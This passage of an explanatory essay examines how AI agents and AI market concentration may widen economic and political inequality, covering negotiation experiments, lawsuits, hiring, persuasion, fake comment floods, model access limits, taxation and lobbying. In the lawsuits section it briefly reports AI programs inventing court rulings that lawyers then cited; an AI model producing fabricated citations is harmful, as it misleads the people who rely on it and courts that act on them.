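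Employees didn't seem to notice any of this. On a scale where 4 means fair to both parties, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This comparison is weak evidence, since a sample of 28 would more often than not miss even a true two-to-one preference. The fairness ratings are more convincing because they cover many more deals. If people can't tell that their agent is losing them money, they have no reason to replace it.

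Some employees had asked for a tough negotiator. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the remaining difference, about $1, could easily have been chance. Tough negotiators didn't get buyers lower prices either. Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions.

The data support that conclusion for prices but don't settle it for the chance of selling. Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, not far below the 6.6 points for the better model, but the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 8 points to a rise of about 18. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but employees chose their own instructions, and people who ask for a tough agent may differ in other ways.

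The stakes were small, and the participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice because he would meet these people again. Nobody was trying to trick the agents, as a dishonest company might. Both models are out of date, and today's cheap models may bargain better than Opus 4.5 did, though that wouldn't help anyone whose opponent has upgraded too.

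Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a larger follow-up, addresses the problem of small numbers. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books. The company then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. But the markets fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their users' tastes, a problem that better negotiating doesn't solve. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked a pair of books as its user would have 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

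### Weak sellers and generous buyers

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested larger purchases, though only in simulation. Nine models bargained with each other over electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer and seller agents both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget.

Zhu and colleagues measured what a weaker agent costs its user by starting with DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, on both sides, then replacing one side with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more, and weaker sellers took in 7 to 14 percent less. The researchers describe these sellers as earning less, but the figures are for revenue, so profit falls by a much larger percentage. If a dealer buys a car for 17,000 dollars and would normally sell it for 20,000, a price 14 percent lower cuts the profit from 3,000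 dollars to 200.

In these simulations, the seller's model generally mattered much more than the buyer's. The choice of buyer changed the average discount by 2.6 percentage points when the weakest model was selling, while the choice of seller changed it by 14.9 points when the weakest model was buying. A shopper therefore gained little from a better model, but a small shop with a poor agent could lose most of its profit to customers with good ones.

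Agents with generous budgets got smaller discounts than agents with tight ones, by nearly 9 percentage points at the extremes, so wealth doesn't always help. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer who can't afford the full price can only close a deal at a discount. But many agents with large budgets also accepted the first offer they could afford, and some revealed their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Poorer users faced a different danger, because weak models sometimes agreed to spend more than the user had, most often when the budget was low. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in about 12 percent of cases.

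Small price differences can add up over a lifetime. Suppose a household negotiates 20,000 dollars of purchases a year. Paying 2 percent too much costs it 400 dollars a year. Investing that amount each year at a 4 percent return would instead produce about 22,000 dollars after 30 years. At the 12 percent from Project Deal, the loss would be six times as large. Neither figure is a forecast, since many shops don't negotiate and second-hand goods have unusually flexible prices. But even the smaller sum is many times what the typical family in the poorest quarter of Americans owns.

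### Who writes the instructions

In a 2025 study by Alex Imas, Lee and Misra, people in an experimental market wrote the instructions for their own agents. Results varied more between the agents than between people who bargained directly, although many had expected AI to make outcomes more alike, according to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). Users' demographic characteristics and how they instructed the agent both affected how well it did, which Anthropic acknowledges is somewhat at odds with its own result.

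The interviews may explain the difference. Claude asked Anthropic's employees questions and the company turned their answers into instructions for the agent, so the employees never had to write any. Someone who is bad at briefing an agent loses less when the agent asks the right questions. If that is the reason, designers could easily remove part of skilled users' advantage. More variation increases entrenchment only if the people who are already ahead write the better instructions.

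### When bargaining becomes cheap

Companies now set many prices without negotiating because haggling takes too much staff time. A supermarket chain with 5,000 small suppliers may negotiate only with the largest 100 and offer the others standard terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that agents let firms bargain with suppliers they could never have negotiated with individually. The agents' gains multiply across thousands of contracts, but so do their systematic mistakes, such as accepting a deal that is worse than no deal. A small supplier that used to get standard terms could face an expert negotiator for the first time.

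Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to negotiate ever more often, much as trading programs now buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. They warn that this could widen the gap between users with better and worse agents. A simple calculation supports this warning. Suppose a slightly better agent wins 55 percent of bargains, all of equal value. It will come out ahead about 84 percent of the time over 101 bargains, and 99.9 percent of the time over 1,001. Luck evens out over many bargains, so a small advantage becomes nearly as decisive as a large one. Frequent bargaining doesn't make each loss bigger, though, and an agent that loses a few cents each time may still save its user time worth more than the money lost.

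People may knowingly accept worse decisions to save effort. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh the two. A wealthy person with little free time might choose a mediocre agent and never check its work.

### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways one side can have an advantage in AI agents: availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. A person may lack one because no company offers it in their country, they can't afford it, or they don't know how to use it. Quality includes how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, how it tends to behave, and which outside systems it can use. An agent that can log in to a bank and move money is worth more than an equally clever one that can only give advice. Quantity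 is the number of agents someone can run at once.

Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from earlier technology partly because someone can run hundreds of them, which is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. Unlike a second copy of a word processor, which is useless to a single writer, a second agent can try another approach to the same problem.

Extra attempts help more when they differ from one another. Suppose a richer side asks its agents for 100 drafts of an argument, a poorer side asks for 10, and each submits its best. If every draft is independent and equally likely to be the best of all, the richer side's chance of having the best one is 100/110, or 91 percent. Tullock's contest formula gives the same result at a decisiveness of r = 1. But copies of one model tend to produce drafts with the same ideas. If the number of different drafts grows only with the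 square root of the total, the richer side has 10 and the poorer side about 3.2, and the richer side's chance falls to 76 percent, the formula's result at r = 0.5.

Sharp and colleagues cite research suggesting that returns from adding agents diminish sharply when the agents are alike, and that a varied group of weaker agents can sometimes beat a single stronger one. Someone with little money could therefore use a few different cheap models instead of one expensive model. But a richer opponent can also mix models, and can spend more on coordinating them.

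### Remedies and their weaknesses

The most ambitious remedy that Sharp and colleagues discuss is universal basic agency, which would entitle everyone to an AI agent good enough to be useful. Governments could run these agents themselves or subsidise private ones. The agents would help most with solvable tasks, such as filling in forms or claiming benefits.

In a contest, the value of a public allowance of AI agents depends on how spending turns into results. If one side runs 10 agents and the other runs 1, and the state gives each side 5 more, the richer side's chance of winning falls from 91 to 71 percent when chances are proportional to the number of agents (r = 1). Under Hirshleifer's alternative formula, where only the difference in spending counts, the richer side is still 9 agents ahead and its chance stays the same. A public agent could also make matters worse if everyone came to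 depend on one supplier, which Sharp and colleagues warn would weaken competition.

A government could instead limit how many agents anyone may use, or transfer computing power from large users to small ones. Sharp and colleagues object that limits could slow innovation and that transfers could take resources from large projects that benefit everyone. Timing is also difficult, because a government that acts early doesn't know what it is regulating, but by the time it knows more, companies and users may have settled into arrangements that are hard to change.

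Courts offer limited protection because a legal claim usually requires a particular wrong, while the harm here comes from many small disadvantages that add up. An employee whose agent overpaid by $2.45 for a second-hand lamp has no obvious claim against anyone and may not know about the loss.

Whether people can use an AI agent can also depend on the companies they want it to bargain with. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. But many websites block agents or forbid them in their terms of service. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over agent access to its site, and Pattison and colleagues see a legal standard emerging in that case under which an agent would need the website's permission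 as well as the user's.

They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be allowed to send an agent, that both agents and websites should be open about what they are doing, and that websites should restrict agents only to prevent specific harms. Websites have reason to be cautious, since some automated visitors copy their content or overload their servers, and a legitimate agent can look much like a malicious one. But poorer users would benefit more from a right of access than from a cheap agent that every shop blocks.

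### Lawsuits

AI can help most in a lawsuit when a person would otherwise have no lawyer. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's $1,000 deposit. A lawyer would charge $1,200 and win 80 percent of the time, so hiring one would lose the tenant money on average, and the landlord knows it. If an AI program costs $30 and gives the tenant a 60 percent chance of winning, suing is worth $570 on average. The landlord now has a reason to return the deposit before the tenant sues.

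The same fall in cost helps companies that sue in bulk. Suppose a debt collector pays 100 dollars to file a claim and recovers the debt 40 percent of the time. Suing is worthwhile only for debts above 250 dollars. If AI cuts the cost to 20 dollars, suing becomes worthwhile for any debt above 50 dollars. Many people who owe small sums would face a lawsuit for the first time, and those who don't reply would usually lose. Whether AI helps poorer people in these cases depends on how many use it to defend themselves.

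People who use AI also have to know when it is wrong. AI programs have invented court rulings, and judges have fined lawyers who cited them. A lawyer can check whether a ruling exists in minutes, but a tenant may not know how.

When both sides already have lawyers, AI may only lead each side to do more legal work, as Turner expected. But judges can't speed up in the same way. If a court decides 1,000 cases a year and filings rise to 1,500, after two years a new case has to wait a year. In a dispute over 1,000 dollars, the landlord can wait, but the tenant may need the money for the next flat and settle for 400. The richer side then gains from the delay even if its arguments are no better.

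Decisiveness probably varies by type of case. It should be low in a dispute over a deposit, which depends mainly on the lease and some photographs, and higher in a patent dispute with thousands of documents. This is still only reasoning, and testing it would require court records that show who used AI, what they spent and who won.

### Job applications

In Qiu and colleagues' model, employers learn less from applicants' work once AI can polish all of it. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) looks at what happens to applicants when the number of places is fixed. Its example is the market for research assistants in economics, who often accept low pay for several years in the hope that a professor's recommendation will get them into a leading doctoral programme.

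In Wang's model, AI lets all assistants produce more impressive work, but universities don't admit more students. Each piece of good work therefore improves an assistant's chances of admission less than before, and assistants can end up worse off even though they are more productive. Professors also learn less about them from routine work.

In a simple example, 100 people apply for 10 jobs. Twenty of them are able, and before AI only those 20 can write a strong application, so each has a 50 percent chance of being hired. AI then lets 60 of the others write equally strong ones. If the employer chooses at random among these 80, each has a 12.5 percent chance, and on average only 2.5 of the jobs go to able applicants. The 60 weaker applicants gain at the expense of the able ones, and wealth doesn't affect who gains.

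But employers rarely choose at random for long. Suppose 16 of the 80 know somebody at the company, and it fills half the jobs from this group. Their chance is now 31 percent, compared with 8 percent for the rest. AI has made the written application matter less and personal connections matter more. Wang expects professors to base their recommendations more on creative work they have seen their student assistants do. That would be fairer to able students who get these positions, but it would also make getting one more important, and a student with no savings may be unable to live on the pay.

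Wang offers no data on AI, but he cites evidence that researchers were working harder to compete for a limited number of journal places long before it. Between the 1970s and the early 2010s, submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled while the number of published articles fell. The journals' acceptance rate dropped from about 15 percent to 6 percent, and the average paper became nearly three times as long.

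Wang suggests that universities require applicants to disclose their use of AI, and question some of them in person or check whether their results can be reproduced. A short conversation could restore much of the lost information, because someone who did the work can explain it. But interviews take staff time, so large employers can conduct more of them, and applicants with expensive coaching may still do better.

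### Public argument

Skilled persuaders used to be expensive to hire. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A small charity that could never afford a champion debater may now be able to use an AI that persuades people more effectively.

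Evidence that AI can persuade people better than human experts doesn't show what happens when both sides of an argument use AI. If two equally persuasive systems argue opposite sides to the same voter, their effects may largely cancel out. If only one reaches the voter, its advantage over human persuaders matters a great deal. The result therefore suggests that persuasive skill is becoming widely available while access to an audience stays scarce. A campaign that can pay to contact a million people gains more from a persuasive AI than one that can contact a thousand, even if both use the same system.

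Cheap persuasion can also raise costs for all competitors, such as charities seeking donations. If AI persuades people to give more in total, several charities can gain at once. But if people have a fixed sum in mind, each charity must pay for AI just to keep its share.

American government agencies usually have to invite public comments when they propose a new rule, and anyone can send one. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-funded groups could use large numbers of AI agents to overwhelm these consultations. They give no example, but simpler software has already done this. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for 8.5 million of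 the fake comments, and a 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal had submitted more than 7 million with automated software.

A student with a computer submitted nearly as many comments as an industry did, so money gave little advantage in volume. The volume probably had little effect on the decision, since agencies are supposed to weigh arguments, not count votes. The main effect was to bury real comments under fake ones. Earlier campaigns often repeated the same text, which officials could detect. AI makes fake comments harder to detect because a language model can write each one differently.

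Agencies could limit the damage from a flood of comments by using AI to group similar arguments and find new ones. They could also require proof of identity, though this might discourage people who fear retaliation from an employer or a landlord. Until such defences work, a flood does most harm to people who have no other way to reach an agency, whereas a company with a lobbyist can ask for a meeting.

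## Who controls the most capable AI

Charities, landlords and tenants all get access to AI through the company that trained it or one that runs another company's model. If only a few companies can build the best models, they can set the price and choose their customers.

### Why there might be few suppliers

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. If training costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $20 a year, a company with 100 million customers has to charge each of them $30 to break even in the first year, while a company with 10 million has to charge $120. Economists call this an economy of scale. AI also has economies of scope. The same model can draft contracts and write software, so a company that sells to one industry already has most of what it needs to sell to another.

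In his July 2026 speech, Barr cited a 2025 paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra that traces these economies to data, computing power and improvements in the models themselves. He said the returns to scale help explain why giant companies do so much of the investing in AI. When chips or electricity run short, computing power goes to the highest bidder, like Hirsch's houses in a sought-after street. A newcomer then also has to outbid companies that already earn billions.

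When users correct an answer or give up on it, they give the company data it can use to improve its model and attract more users. But a company learns very little from the millionth complaint about the same mistake, so a smaller rival may learn nearly as much from far fewer users. A rival can also train its own model on the leader's answers, and the leader can't easily prevent this while it sells those answers to the public.

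AI also helps build better AI. A company can use its newest model to develop the next one months before it sells either, so its researchers have help that no rival can buy. Barr gave this as a reason the leaders' advantage could be greater than in earlier waves of computing.

### Barr's two futures

At Yale in November, Barr described two ways the market could develop. In the first, AI companies keep competing until AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity, with gains widely shared", much as the internet did, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Small businesses would have skills and information that only larger ones can afford today. In the second, a few companies win and most of the gains go to their owners. The great majority of businesses would have limited access to improving AI and benefit less from it, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Η AI χωρίς δικλείδες ασφαλείας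 ενέχει τον κίνδυνο διεύρυνσης της ανισότητας* (2026). Large businesses could afford to keep investing, while smaller ones would lose market share, Asianet Newsable reported.

Barr saw support for the hopeful future in the fairly broad access to AI so far, in smaller models that may be enough for most businesses, and in evidence that AI is raising demand and adding jobs in some sectors. He saw support for the other future in economies of scale, in earlier advances in high technology that strengthened the leading companies, and in the fall in labour's share of income.

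The evidence of broad access concerns today's market, so it is compatible with the argument that scale may concentrate the market later. Cheap AI for ordinary work could also coexist with a few dominant companies selling the best AI. The labour share began to decline long before AI chatbots, so its decline is weak evidence for either outcome.

### How contested the lead is

The lead has changed hands quickly in 2026. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first with 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. In November, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index by the research group Epoch AI, but trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index.

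This is good evidence that no single company is entrenched, but all of these models come from two companies. Customers can benefit when two suppliers keep overtaking each other, even if no other company can compete with them.

Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, put more pressure on the leaders. Late in September, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of other open-weight models but about 12 points behind the leader. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average.

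If open-weight models lag the best models by a few months, that matters much less for solvable work than for contested work. Someone who needs a reliable booking system can wait until an open-weight model can build it, and loses only the time spent waiting. Someone in a bidding war needs a model as good as the other side's on the day, and by the time open-weight models reach that level, the other side has something better. Open-weight models also depend on companies paying to train them and then giving them away. If those companies stop, the existing models will remain available but fall further behind.

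AI prices have fallen even faster than the lead has changed hands. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites Dave Friedman's argument that the price per token has fallen roughly two-hundred-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost 50 cents a year from now. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Newer models may also use more tokens, because they work through a problem at length before they answer. If the price per token falls two-hundred-fold but the model uses 20 times as many tokens, the job becomes only ten times cheaper.

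### Cheap ordinary AI and an expensive edge

The best AI performance can get more expensive even as the price of matching earlier models falls. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Users can also spend more on a single job by letting a model work for longer or running many copies.

The table shows how both trends can continue together. It assumes, for illustration, that each year the price of any fixed level of performance falls tenfold and the price of the best available performance doubles.

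| | Job done as well as the best AI can do it today | Job done as well as the best AI can do it that year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $10 | $10 |
| In one year | $1 | $20 |
| In two years | $0.10 | $40 |

A small firm that can spend $10 a job has access to the best AI today but loses that access within a year, even though the AI it can buy keeps improving. The firm loses nothing if it uses AI to do its accounts, but it may end up worse off than it is now if it uses AI to negotiate with a company that spends $40 a job. Barr similarly said in July that employees with the most advanced and expensive models might win out over those with basic ones.

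The value of a stronger model's advantage depends on how much the contest decides. In a market held in Anthropic's office, using the stronger model was worth 12 or 13 percent of an item's price. That would easily justify a large fee for using the model to sell an office building, but not to sell a used bicycle.

Companies with the most capable models also have to earn back their costs before others catch up. If a model costs $1 billion to train and a nearly free substitute appears after three months, the company has to make most of its money in those three months. Fast imitation therefore narrows the company's lead and takes away income for its next model, since customers who are content with the substitute won't pay for the original.

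### When a lead feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) works out when an early lead in AI grows and when it fades. He models two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace people in any job. He tracks the leader's advantage in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware.

These gaps between the leader and the follower can widen one another. Wider use provides experience that improves the AI (with strength β), better AI gets more use (ρ), and the leader's extra income pays for more hardware (μ). Meanwhile, the follower copies and invests, which tends to close each gap. A closing rate of 0.14 a year, for example, would halve a gap in about five years if the other gaps did not widen it.

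Write q, d and h for the closing rates of the gaps in quality, use and hardware. If hardware is plentiful, a lead feeds itself when

β × ρ > q × d

If hardware is scarce, it limits how much AI the leader can use, and when investment responds quickly the condition becomes

β × μ > q × (h − μ)

The table applies both conditions to three of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios. All three closing rates are the same within each scenario.

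| Scenario | β | ρ | μ | q, d and h | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress hits a wall | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.005 < 0.063, lead fades | 0.0005 < 0.060, lead fades |
| Stable gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.080 > 0.023, lead grows | 0.010 < 0.015, lead fades |
| Strong learning from use | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.810 > 0.040, lead grows | 0.090 > 0.020, lead grows |

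In the middle scenario, a hardware shortage protects the follower because the leader can't use its better AI widely enough to pull away. But if the leader's income fed into hardware twice as strongly (μ = 0.1), the lead would grow despite the shortage (0.020 against 0.0075). Scarce chips can therefore slow a leader down or shut out its rivals, depending on how much of its gains the leader reinvests.

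A lead in quality can also grow without either loop if better AI speeds up AI development enough to outweigh copying. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions, and in about half of them the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96 percent of these extreme cases, he had assumed that AI speeds up its own development this much. Of the rest, reinvesting income in hardware produced 80 and learning from use produced two. The lead eventually disappeared in about a fifth of all the simulations. Extending the leader's head start from 3 months to 24 barely changed how often that happened, but it made the extreme cases more common.

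These shares aren't probabilities, and Sytsma presents his results as conditional on his assumptions rather than as forecasts. He drew each simulation's rate of change in the quality gap at random from −0.30 to 0.50, with all values equally likely. A positive rate means that the gap widens by itself, so about five eighths of the simulations assumed that it does. More than half of the rest ended in convergence. The upper limit of 0.50 combines an estimate that AI could make software progress about four times as fast with assumptions that half of this progress matters for the quality of the technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If rivals can copy nearly everything, the true figure could be close to zero or negative.

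The model also describes countries, and a company's lead should be easier to break than a country's. An engineer can take what she knows to a competitor, and a customer can switch suppliers in an afternoon. But a company can also buy its rival, which a country can rarely do.

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a collapse in AI investment, like those that hit the railways, could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A start-up that depends on investors' money may not survive a year without it. A company with large profits from advertising or online shopping can wait out the crash, then buy the start-up's chips and hire its staff cheaply. A fall in the stock market could therefore reduce the wealth of AI's owners while leaving fewer companies in control of the technology.

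Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds only once the leader is five times as rich. In the extreme cases that didn't depend on self-improving AI, strong measures to slow the leader's technology and hardware prevented the 100-fold gap 93 percent of the time. In the cases that did, they prevented it only about 12 percent of the time. Governments that wait for proof of a lasting lead may therefore act too late, but if they act early, they may restrict a company or country whose lead would have faded anyway.

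### When money is not enough

In 2026, AI companies began to withhold some abilities even from customers who could pay. On 1 September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety rules. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos and warned in the model's system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-funded attackers. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September and restricted initial access to it.

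The case for such limits is strong in cybersecurity, because a model that can find weaknesses for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers to exploit. If defenders get the model first, they can repair their software before attackers have the same help. A repair to a widely used program also protects everyone who installs it, including people who never use the model. A company can loosen a limit later, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

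But early access also gives companies an advantage over those that have to wait. Suppose a large bank and a small one each have 100 security weaknesses, and the large bank finds and repairs 80 of its own during three months of early access. When the model becomes available to everyone, attackers can use it to search both banks, and the small one still has all 100 weaknesses. The large bank's staff have also had three months of practice with the model. Companies with big security teams are the obvious candidates for early access because they can use the model well and keep it secure, and they are usually already ahead of their competitors.

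The effect of a limit on access depends on its design. If a developer blocks only help with hacking, a small firm can still use the model to write contracts, which it could not do if it were shut out entirely. Developers could also reserve places for hospitals and for the volunteers who maintain free software, publish their reasons for admitting people, and set a date when the limit ends. However, every additional user makes a leak or misuse more likely. None of these rules would remove the developer's advantage, because its own staff can work with the unrestricted model.

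*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown in AI development among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. The effect depends on who has to stop. Rivals gain on the leaders if only the leaders slow down, but if everyone must stop at once, the leaders keep their place and can go on selling the best models while nobody is allowed to build a better one. Safety rules that cost every developer the same amount are also a greater burden on small ones. A slowdown may still be justified if reducing the danger is worth the loss of competition, but these effects give the leaders a commercial reason to help write the rules.

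### Competition or a tax

If a few companies do make large profits, governments could tax them. Wossnig simulates an economy in which the owner of AI earns a profit beyond the normal return on machines by charging more than the AI costs to provide. In the main version, this extra profit stays at an eighth of a country's output. If the share rises with automation, it reaches about a quarter, and in an extreme case nearly half. Wossnig thinks the share is more likely to grow than to stay constant, because the owner gains more power to set prices as AI becomes essential and fewer companies control the market.

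Which taxes can reach the profit depends on where the owner is. Many of the owners are in the United States, so the money stays there, and Wossnig finds that progressive taxes and wealth taxes can reach it. In a country such as Britain, which imports much of its AI, the profit leaves as a licence fee. British companies count the fee as a cost, so the tax on their profits misses it. A tax on robots also misses it, because the profit comes from the model and not from the machines. In the simulation, the only tax that reaches most of the profit is a levy collected in the customers' country, either on the AI company's sales there or on the fee as it crosses the border.

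The proposals to tax each token that Wossnig discusses have another weakness. If the price of a token really falls two-hundred-fold a year, a fixed tax that starts at 5 percent of the price would be ten times the price a year later. A government that kept cutting the tax in line with the price would soon collect almost nothing per token.

Competition also reduces this profit, by lowering the price. Suppose British firms pay a foreign company 125 for AI that costs 25 to provide, which leaves a profit of 100. A 20 percent levy on the payments collects 25, and the remaining 75 of profit goes abroad. If a rival then enters and the price drops to 35, the firms save 90 and the levy collects only 7. The country is 97 better off than with neither the levy nor the rival, compared with 25 from the levy alone, and only 3 goes abroad as profit.

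The gain goes to different people, however. A government can spend a levy's proceeds on workers who have lost their jobs, while the 90 goes to the firms that buy AI and reaches their customers only if those firms also compete. Barr said in July that competition alone would not reduce inequality, because how firms and workers divide the gains still depends on the markets for labour and capital.

A levy on sales can also damage competition. If prices had fallen to 30, the levy would take 6 from a company that makes a profit of 5, and a newcomer with little money would be the first to leave the market. A tax on profit avoids this because it collects little where competition keeps prices low and a lot where one company can charge what it likes. A government could introduce it without knowing which of Barr's futures to expect, but it would first have to stop companies from moving their profit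 to another country on paper.

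## How wealth turns into political power

A tax on AI profits needs a government willing to collect it, and the companies that would owe the tax can spend some of those profits to prevent it. Money pays for election campaigns, lobbyists, news outlets and experts, which may bring influence over the rules, and favourable rules protect the money. If each of these steps worked reliably, the rich could use politics to entrench their wealth even in a country where everyone had the same AI. Political scientists have tested the steps, mostly in the United States, and several are weaker than people tend to assume.

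### What money buys

Candidates who spend more usually win, but partly because donors like to back winners. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which voters a campaign contacts. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact in general elections had zero effect on which candidate Americans chose. Campaigns can persuade more voters in primaries, where candidates of the same party compete and voters can't go by the party label.

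Donations are better at getting access to lawmakers and their senior staff. In an earlier experiment by Kalla and Broockman, an activist group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. It told a random set of offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they lived in the district. The member of Congress or the chief of staff came to the meeting 12.5 percent of the time when the office was told the visitors were donors, and 2.4 percent of the time when it wasn't. The experiment ended with the meeting, so it can't show whether any votes changed. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress, and roughly three quarters of the results showed no clear effect.

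In 1972, Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics when a government decision can be worth billions to their industry. Most votes may not be for sale, and companies may also wait for each other to pay for lobbying. Suppose a rule is worth $10 billion to an industry, and $50 million of lobbying raises the chance of getting it by two percentage points. The industry gains $200 million on average. If 100 equal firms share the benefit, each gains $2 million, so none will fund the lobbying by itself. If two firms share it, each gains $100 million, so either would pay the full $50 million. An AI industry with a few dominant companies should therefore find it easier to lobby than restaurants do.

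Lobbyists also supply expertise. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) describes much of what lobbyists do as free staff work for politicians who already agree with them. A rich industry can give its allies far more of this help than a tenants' association can. AI could narrow this gap by giving every legislator a cheap research assistant, although the assistant might come from a company the legislator wants to regulate.

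The better-funded side in lobbying often fails. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found little connection between a side's resources and its success. On most of the issues, policy didn't change in four years. But the existing rules already reflect past influence, so a rich group that only wants to keep them starts with an advantage.

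Owning a news outlet can move some votes. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared American towns where cable companies had introduced Fox News, a conservative channel, by 2000 with towns where they hadn't. The Republican vote share rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with the channel, which is enough to decide only a very close election.

The last step, turning rules back into money, can be very profitable. In 2004, Congress let American companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) calculated that companies that had lobbied for the change saved $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. The figure is too high as an estimate of what lobbying achieved, because it includes all the savings from the law, and the companies with the most foreign profit had the most reason to lobby. *Connecting to Power*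 (2023), by Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, provides better evidence on entrenchment by matching Italian company records with data on local politicians. Market leaders were more likely than their competitors to employ a politician, and less likely to innovate. Politically connected firms also survived longer and grew larger without becoming more productive.

Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the best-known attempt to measure the whole chain at once. It compares 1,779 proposed policies with the opinions of rich and middle-income Americans, and finds that middle-income opinion had almost no independent influence on what the government did. But the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) looked at the 185 on which the groups disagreed, and found that the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle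 47 percent. In these data, then, the rich have a small edge. The data exclude proposals that never got far enough for pollsters to ask about them.

### Why rulers have shared power

Voters can limit the political power of the wealthy only while governments have to respect their votes. Many historians and political scientists think rulers came to share power because they needed large numbers of people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A king who wanted money for a war had to bargain with merchants who could hide theirs. In 1918, near the end of a war that had depended on conscripts and factory workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. If machines can do the work, generate the state's revenue and fight its wars, rulers lose these reasons to share power.

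In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe democracy as a bargain between a small elite and everyone else. Occasionally, such as after a lost war or an economic crisis, the majority becomes able to revolt. The elite can use force or promise to share its wealth, but everyone knows it could break that promise once the crisis passes. Giving people the vote solves this problem because the majority can still set taxes after the danger of revolt has gone.

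The elite therefore compares the cost of repression with the cost of democracy. This table uses invented numbers to show what each would cost an elite that has an income of 100 and would lose everything in a revolution.

| Situation | Cost of repression | Cost of democracy | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 25 | Democracy |
| Wealth is more unequal, so voters want higher taxes | 40 | 60 | Repression |
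| AI makes surveillance and policing cheap | 15 | 25 | Repression |
| Policing is cheap, but public income from AI keeps taxes on the elite low | 15 | 5 | Democracy |

In this model, people's power comes from the threat they pose. A general strike is dangerous because it stops production, so it would lose most of its force if machines kept the factories running. A revolt would still be possible unless machines also did the policing. In the last row, the elite has less to fear from voters because the government has its own source of income.

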